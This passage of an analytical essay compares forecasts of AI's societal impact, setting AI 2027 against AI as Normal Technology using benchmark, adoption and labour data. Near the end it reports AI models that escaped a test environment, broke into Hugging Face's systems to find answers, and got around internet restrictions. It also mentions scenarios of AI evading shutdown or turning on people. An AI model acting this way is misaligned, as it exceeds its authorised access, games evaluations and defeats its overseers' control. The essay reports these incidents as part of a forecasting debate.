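| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

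The gap between the groups' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's estimates fell. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so argument does not seem to have been the main cause.

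The odds implied by the two medians differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end. Under Bayes' rule, if people start with different credences but interpret all new evidence in the same way, the ratio between their odds stays the same. If Pettigrew's account is right, we should therefore expect people with different starting points to converge little, even after a long exchange of shared evidence. The limited convergence does not prove the account, because the participants may also have interpreted the evidence differently. The groups do not seem to have misunderstood each other, since they could summarise each other's arguments well.

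Scholars who collaborate with their opponents also often show little convergence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, when scholars were asked whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, about 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent gave an answer amounting to "it was complicated".

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, both often-debated topics, were weak cruxes. If that holds more widely, much of the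 news about AI will barely change this disagreement.

On Babic's measure, a credence is riskier the further it is from 0.5, so the skeptics in this study were bolder than the concerned group. The skeptics' credence of 0.12 per cent carries an epistemic risk of 0.249, close to the maximum, while the concerned group's 20 per cent carries 0.09. Many people would find this backwards, because they do not regard an even chance of human extinction as the safe default. They judge boldness by distance from what the evidence or common experience suggests.

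The skeptics thought the risk was low but still took it seriously. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. Their views on policy were not far from those of the people they disagreed with.

The study is of limited use for judging whether AI will transform society, because Rosenberg and colleagues selected participants by their opinions about catastrophe. The two groups gave nearly the same probability that AI would surpass people in most cognitive work by 2100, so many of the "skeptics" may have been transformationalists in Fisher and Severini's terms. The question closest to transformation was when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the groups' median answers were 405 years apart. Some skeptics thought that AI would also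 need strong physical abilities to have severe effects, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The results also cannot show how common either view is among experts, because the participants were few and were chosen for their strong disagreement.

In explaining their views, the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrives. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated. This difference is close to what Fisher and Severini seem to mean by tolerance for epistemic risk, since someone who accepts a long chain of reasoning about something that has never happened accepts more chances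 to be wrong.

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people take a change of mind among peers they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, but social pressure could have the same effect. They also leave open how much of the disagreement comes from explicit argument and how much from worldviews that people find hard to put into words.

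Hinton's answer, that optimists and pessimists differ in mood and disposition, would fit these results, though he was talking about whether AI will turn out well. Gloominess and boldness are different traits, so a depressed person might expect the worst from AGI and still be very reluctant to say that it is coming.

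## What each side expects over time

Temperament is hard to measure, but most people in the debate give dates for their predictions, which can be checked against events. Some forecast only the near future. The table marks refusals separately because declining to forecast 2050 is different from predicting that little will have changed by then.

| Position | Next few years | About ten years | Mid-century | Beyond |
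|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalism (Kurzweil) | Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper | The same | Singularity in the mid-2040s | Intelligence spreads through the universe |
| Weak transformationalism (Bostrom) | No firm date | Human-level AI possible | Human-level AI probable, superintelligence perhaps soon after | Posthumanity likely, with no date |
| Weak transformationalism (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen) | Daily life probably much the same until 2029, though strong AGI in 2027 is plausible | Strong AGI more likely than not, then superintelligence | No separate forecast, since the main change would probably be over | No separate forecast |
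| *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Much like 2025 | Gradual adoption, no strong AGI; **decline** to describe a scenario | People still outperform AI in many jobs; **decline** to describe a scenario | **Decline** to answer |
| Weak skepticism (Modis) | No new milestone as important as AI in 2023 | The same | Next milestone in 2050 to 2052 | Milestones further and further apart |
| Strong skepticism, abstaining (Acemoglu) | Very small productivity gains | At most 0.66 per cent in total | **Declines** to answer | **Declines** to answer |
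| Strong skepticism, denying | No machine intelligence | None | None | None |

Nobody can test Kurzweil's or Modis's main forecast for about twenty years. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both from April 2025, disagree about the next ten years, and their supporters have argued with each other in detail.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit neatly into any of the four positions. Like weak skeptics, they expect slow change over decades, and like abstainers, they decline to predict anything beyond that. But they compare AI with electricity, and in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics".

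They defend their refusal with an analogy in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to imagine an industrial world, but futile to predict electricity or computers. This is a good reason not to describe daily life in 2045. It fits less well with their expectation that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years, which is a long-range forecast, though not a detailed one.

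### Automated research in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. They measure the speedup with a "progress multiplier", where 1.5 means that researchers make as much progress on algorithms in a week with AI as they would in a week and a half without it.

They estimate that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by *m* therefore multiplies the overall pace by 0.5 + 0.5*m*. The last column applies this formula to the scenario.

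| Date in the scenario | AI system | Multiplier for algorithms | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | The latest version of Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good at research engineering as the top experts | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 | 2.5 |

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model by March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times human speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because experiments still take time and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. OpenBrain then uses its automated coders to build training exercises for skills Agent-3 lacks, such as "research taste", the judgement of which experiments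 are worth running. As AI acquires these skills, the remaining human bottlenecks disappear, and by the end of 2027 AI is better than people at everything.

Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the process has limits. If ordinary research would exhaust the possible improvements in five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. They expect AI to become superhuman before it reaches such a limit. They also think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower than in the story, so they could take as long as about five years.

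Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that, in this scenario, the intelligence explosion can happen before AI spreads through the economy. It takes place inside data centres, where slow factory construction and regulation hardly matter. The world outside is otherwise unchanged until superintelligence begins to automate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* outlines two possible results. AI with the wrong goals could turn against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If developers give it the right goals, power by default goes to a few dozen technology leaders and American officials.

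### Separate stages in *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a new capability affects society only at the end of a long process with four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, and *innovation* turns them into products. People then have to adopt the products, and institutions have to adapt to them. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan illustrated the stages with large language models, a code editor that uses them, individuals making simple apps with the editor, and extremely personalised software.

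Suppose the four stages take three, two, five and twenty years, one after another. Automated research that cut the first stage from three years to three weeks would shorten the whole process only from thirty years to about twenty-seven. In reality the stages overlap, but faster invention still does little to speed up the later ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the later stages are slow because mistakes in the real world can do serious harm. A program can learn chess in hours by playing millions of games against itself. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades, because they had to show that each version was safe before they could collect more data on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a tool for predicting sepsis that appeared accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Institutions can be slower still. In a September 2025 guide in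 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by failing to modernise it are obvious.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that such limits are fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades may show only that today's AI needs far more data than a person does. This argument is strong for driving but weaker for medical trials, where even a brilliant researcher has to wait to see which patients get better.

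The AI Futures Project also argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that cautious hospitals are the wrong example. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two sides disagree about how people use AI now as well as how they will use it in the future.

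The two sides disagree most deeply over what a superintelligent system could do about the later stages. The AI Futures Project thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the adopters that matter most, and that a company with superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They are right that a system cannot change a law by improving its own code, but one far better than people at persuasion or planning might help its owners change the law.

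### What the two groups agreed on

In their joint essay in Asterisk, which the researcher Nicholas Carlini organised and first drafted, the two groups agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They thought a single AI system might beat human experts on the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and even on all three versions of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test general reasoning. Both expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science".

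The AI 2027 group agreed to this last forecast "only barely". Its members' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, so an arrival before 2029 would not have surprised them very much.

Both groups also thought that automating one part of AI research would shift the bottleneck to another part, and that AI would spread fairly gradually through the economy before strong AGI. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI could do all of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that no one could create strong AGI inside a laboratory and that it would have to develop through long experience of the real world, which would limit the pace.

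Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if people developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade (by 2035), their view would have "failed and/or is no longer useful". A slower route to strong AGI might still fit their framework, so its arrival in 2045 would not necessarily refute them. The opposing forecasts are harder to refute by a deadline. Lifland, for example, gave only even odds that strong AGI would arrive by 2035, so its absence then would not prove him wrong.

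Because the two sides agree on so much, most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less useful for deciding between them than it looks. Under Bayes' rule, a result changes the odds between two views only to the extent that one view made it more likely than the other did. If one group gave AI a 70 per cent chance of beating a benchmark by 2028 and the other gave it 60 per cent, success would multiply the odds in favour of the first group's view by less than 1.2.

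### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

The AI 2027 team has repeatedly corrected its dates. Kokotajlo moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 between the project's start in the summer of 2024 and its publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the single most likely year. In July 2025 the team changed its model, which pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. That December it replaced a graph after finding that it had drawn it incorrectly.

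| | Median for strong AGI, April 2025 | Median for strong AGI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

In seven months, the expected date moved two to four years later. That counts against the original timing, but the mechanism could still be right, since automated research could cause the same acceleration in 2032.

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 was bound to get some things wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a vaguer forecast would be more likely to be true. If ten independent details are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 per cent. A fair critic should therefore look at the pace of the main trend before counting wrong details.

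Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests that his technical predictions deserve more trust than his predictions about social effects. In his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, he foresaw that AI systems would reason in written steps, that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded in a discussion with one of them.

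One of the economic forecasts in *AI 2027* seems to be on track. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave their invented company revenue of $35 billion in 2026. In August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, up from just over $20 billion at the start of the year (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). Its actual revenue for 2026 could therefore be close to the forecast. This is some evidence that customers value AI, but a normal technology can also make a company very rich.

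### Benchmarks

AI benchmark scores have risen about as fast as either group thought possible. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between and reduced it to 43 problems, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

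ARC-AGI-3 presents AI systems with unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading system was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software for comparing systems, and 99.9 per cent with software that included memory features designed by OpenAI. Whether the benchmark has already been solved depends on which score one accepts, but even the lower one is far above the March result.

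These scores fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expected them because they think benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning that a high score does not show that AI can do the work a test is supposed to represent. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, is a good example. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's problems that systems often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had checks that rejected correct answers. It also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems during training. Lifland and his colleagues accept that there is a gap between test scores and useful work, but think it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

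Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that is easier to test, that AI would be unable to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because giving to charity is not necessarily against a donor's interests. But it is the kind of result Narayanan and Kapoor thought unlikely, and it makes persuasion a doubtful example of a skill in which people are already close to the limit.

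### The length of tasks

Kokotajlo and colleagues based much of their timeline on METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon rose from 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. In March, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. That month it also corrected its method, which lowered some recent results by up to 20 per cent.

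The forecast in *AI 2027* depends on this trend speeding up. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that time horizons had been doubling every four months since 2024, and that if each doubling kept getting faster, AI might by March 2027 succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person years. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project still estimated a doubling time of about four months.

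A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes seven doublings, so reaching that level by March 2027 would require the horizon to double roughly every 52 days. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 128 hours, or just over three working weeks, by then, and a full working year only in July 2028. This comparison favours the scenario by using a 50 per cent success rate instead of 80 per cent, but it also understates current systems, because 16 hours was a minimum and companies have released stronger systems since. On the best available figures, progress has been very fast, but slower than the scenario requires.

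Researchers can also study individual projects that are too long for a benchmark, but companies do not always publish enough information for this. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody outside Google could tell whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online. They still accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. Kapoor and Narayanan both co-wrote the paper, so the two groups now seem to disagree little about this ability.

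### New mathematics

Both groups forecast that AI would not independently discover new science before 2029, but that forecast now looks doubtful. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model that it has not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

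Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a mistake in its reasoning. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, that nobody had proved it before, and that it is worth knowing. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When reports of the manuscripts spread, mathematicians had been able to read them for only a day, so it was too early to say how many would hold up.

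If even a few important ones do, AI will have made discoveries more than two years earlier than both groups expected. The two groups could still argue about whether AI worked "independently", since people may have chosen the problems, and about whether mathematics counts as science. The second question matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because a mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or permits, so the external bottlenecks they describe hardly apply.

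In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. This makes the result less impressive as an independent discovery.

The mathematical results should still shift opinion somewhat toward the AI 2027 group, which had only barely accepted the shared forecast. Suppose its members had put the chance of such discoveries by 2029 at 40 per cent, and Narayanan and Kapoor at 10 per cent. Confirming the results would then multiply the odds in the first group's favour by four, a much larger change than any benchmark score could justify.

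### Firms, productivity and young workers

Narayanan and Kapoor base their view mainly on social effects, and so far the statistics fit it well. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* forecast that businesses would adopt AI far more slowly than developers improved it. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in about four and a half years, though it could happen sooner because adoption often speeds up in the middle of an S-curve.

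ChatGPT's early growth, which had impressed Guterres, slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a year after reaching 100 million users it apparently had only 200 million. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The researchers who ran it estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. That is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that workers were about 25 per cent more productive while using AI.

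More recent evidence shows that a large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain in what reaches customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents grew from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

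*AI 2027* assumes even larger bottlenecks than these, which are often cited against it. In its story, OpenBrain's huge workforce of AI coders only quadruples the pace of research. Both groups would therefore expect a modest rise in software releases while people still do part of the work.

The employment figures are harder to interpret. Thompson observed in May 2026 that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to automation. His other evidence for slow effects on the labour market, as Kapoor and Narayanan summarised it in their reply, was average economic growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, also found no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was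 19 per cent below that of their peers.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had written that by late 2026 the market for junior programmers would be "in turmoil" while people who could manage AI systems did very well. This fits the gap for young workers better than a simple prediction of slow, even change. The match is still weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because ordinary technologies have also made some entry-level jobs scarce, and the gap could have causes other than AI.

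Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect fairly normal adoption until AI is close to strong AGI. Slow adoption in 2026 is a good argument against anyone who promised a transformed economy by now, but they made no such promise. Some observers still consider the matter settled. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians published by How to Think About Technology in November 2026, finds that people are taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable", which may be true but is consistent with what Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect.

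### Whether research has begun to speed up

The best place to look for a difference between the two views is inside the AI companies, where the acceleration begins in *AI 2027*. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if researchers achieved it.

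Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic made this estimate with its own models and has an interest in appearing to be ahead, so outsiders should treat the exact number with caution. Still, such a steep rise would be surprising if self-improvement were far off.

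Independent tests suggest that AI agents still can't do an important part of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, summarise the finding as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two papers are a very small sample, and the result also fits *AI 2027*, in which AI masters engineering before research taste. In that scenario, Agent-2 is nearly as good an engineer as the top experts in January 2027, but has better research taste than only a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists.

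Narayanan's position has become more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. The original essay had treated that possibility as a side issue. He now says people should take it seriously, but he is not very worried because he thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Derek Thompson and many others share his view of jobs. But because the framework applies only until such a break, it gives little help in judging whether one is about to happen.

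Measures of overall progress can help more. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. The best score rose 17 points in thirteen months, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

If the index rises in proportion to algorithms and computing power together, the old pace would have raised it by about 16 points over those months. With the scenario's multiplier of 1.5 from the start of 2026, it would have risen by about 19. The actual gain is between the two, and the difference is too small to mean much. Steady progress in 2026 therefore doesn't prove *AI 2027* wrong, because Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't expect a clear acceleration that early.

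In the scenario, multipliers of 3 and 4 in 2027 should make the index climb at a rate of about 30 to 37 points a year, at least twice as fast as before. Without a matching jump in spending on computing power, such a rise would be hard to explain unless AI had greatly accelerated AI research. If the index keeps rising by about 15 points a year, the scenario's dates will be wrong, although this would not rule out Kokotajlo's later median of 2030.

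Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow social effects however fast the technology improves, so even a sharp acceleration in AI progress would test only part of their view. To test their prediction about social effects, researchers would have to compare how fast hospitals, courts and factories changed before and after the acceleration.

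## Does belief in transformation help to bring it about?

Forecasts of AGI might affect whether it arrives, because their audience includes the people who would fund and build it. Fisher and Severini end their paper with this possibility, writing that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because "enough powerful competitors within the AI space have come to believe it is so".

### The argument from competition

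They take the argument from Vinge, who counted people's desire to get ahead of one another among the causes of the singularity. They suggest calling this cause a "competition explosion", by analogy with the intelligence explosion. It has four premises:

1. **Belief.** Powerful companies and governments believe that AGI is coming.
2. **Prize.** They believe that whoever builds it first will gain far more than whoever comes second.
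3. **Competition.** They therefore spend more and move faster than they otherwise would, and none of them wants to slow down alone.
4. **Effect.** The extra effort makes AGI more likely, or brings it sooner.

A simple model shows how the third premise follows from the first two. Suppose two equally strong companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion. Racing costs a company $15 billion more than working carefully, but raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent if its rival is careful. The table gives one company's expected gain.

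| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Company races | $65 billion | $35 billion |

Each company can expect $15 billion more if it races, whatever its rival does, so both race. Each can then expect $35 billion, instead of the $50 billion it could expect if both agreed to be careful. But each would gain even more by breaking such an agreement.

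Both companies in this example are certain that the prize exists. For a company with credence *p* in AGI, racing adds only 30*p* billion dollars to its expected winnings and still costs $15 billion, so it should race only if *p* is above 50 per cent. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. This is a problem for Fisher and Severini, who hope that a better appreciation of how hard AGI is to predict will give governments and companies more room to choose. Companies that thought AGI merely possible would still race if the prize were large enough, and they expect a very large one. Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion.

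Vinge's own argument relied less on belief in AGI. He wrote that "every advance in automation" gives such an advantage that banning one would only ensure that someone else got it first. A company can profit from a better coding assistant whether or not it expects AGI, and a long series of profitable steps might lead to AGI without anyone aiming for it. In that case, belief in AGI explains only the spending that companies could not justify by the products they expect to sell soon.

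### What belief cannot do

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to explain what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Belief alone can make the bank fail because a bank depends on its depositors' confidence. AGI, like the superintelligence in Bostrom's argument, also has to be feasible, and belief cannot change whether it is.

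Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AGI is feasible and that, if it is, enthusiasm raises the chance that people build it from 50 to 90 per cent. The overall chance of AGI then rises from 30 to 54 per cent, but no amount of enthusiasm can raise it above 60 per cent.

Governments have acted on such hopes before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to produce general advances in AI. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would get ahead. The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that criticises the power of large technology companies, describes the programme as a failure even by its own standards. Officials' belief in AI was not enough to bring about the advances they wanted, because the technology of the time was not good enough.

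### Moore's law as a shared target

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how statements about a technology's future affect its development. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how a promise can become an obligation. Scientists promise results to get funding, the funders turn the promise into a target, and the scientists have to meet it. Rivals start similar programmes to avoid falling behind. In a 2006 review of the field, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente called expectations "performative", meaning they help to bring about changes in the present, for example by attracting money or dividing up work. People can act on an expectation they don't share if they think others will act on it.

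Moore's law is the standard example. Gordon Moore observed a trend in 1965 and revised his estimate of its pace in 1975, but from the 1990s the chip industry also used the trend as a timetable. Making a new generation of chips requires machines, materials and design software from many companies. These companies need to coordinate, because a supplier that is ready two years early has no customers and one that is two years late delays everyone else. The industry therefore published "roadmaps" of what each part of the process would have to achieve by what year. Companies kept to the law partly because they expected their suppliers and competitors to keep to it.

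The timetable could not overcome physical limits, however. Chip makers had also expected processor speeds to keep rising, but speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot.

AGI is a much less useful target because companies do not agree on what it is. The AI Now Institute points out that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, a definition engineers cannot use to decide what to build next. Belief in AGI can still attract money and talented people to the field, but it cannot coordinate their work the way a table of transistor sizes did.

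Governments help to spread the expectation that AI will transform society. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think this leads to a "lock-in", because governments want returns on their investments in AI and have to keep the promises they have made.

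### Who gains from talk of AGI

According to the AI Now Institute, talk of AGI serves the companies trying to build it. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so large and vague can seem to justify almost anything done to reach it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed worries about data centres' energy use by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, it is better to build the data centres and hope that AGI will find a solution. The institute adds that the claim that AGI is always just ahead sustains investment in computing infrastructure, which a handful of companies control. It similarly criticises people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, arguing that by describing AI as all-powerful, they advertise it and encourage an arms race with China.

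In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that his warnings have led people to accuse his company of hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. He says he works on AI because of what it could do for medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks refusing to build AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Some skeptics accept that people like him are sincere. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares AGI conferences to services of someone else's religion, but describes the people he meets there as well-meaning experts rather than frauds.

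The AI Now Institute is mainly concerned with the effects of talking about AGI, so Amodei's sincerity does not refute it. The argument from competition may even work better if the belief is sincere, since people tend to work harder for a goal they believe in. But a belief can be true even if companies profit from it, as vaccine makers profit from the belief that vaccines work.

Belief in AGI could also change society if AGI never arrives. Salvaggio fears that people who expect superhuman AI within a decade will trust today's unreliable systems with decisions those systems should not make. The AI Now Institute gives the example of officials and commentators who think that governments must be taken apart and rebuilt for AGI. If they acted on this too early, they would damage public services even if the forecast was wrong.

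### The July letter and the pauses at OpenAI

Much of what happened in 2026 fits the argument from competition. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development, and that Anthropic filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public. But that same year, many of the people who most firmly expected AI to transform society asked for AI development to slow down.

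In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models were taking a test of hacking ability and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

About a week later, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They feared that such research would advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They also said that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone, which is the third premise of the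 argument from competition.

The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They did not all agree on what to do. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

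OpenAI also delayed some of its own work. *Path to Astra*, published in September, described a two-week pause in training the company's latest models for release and said that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

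### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

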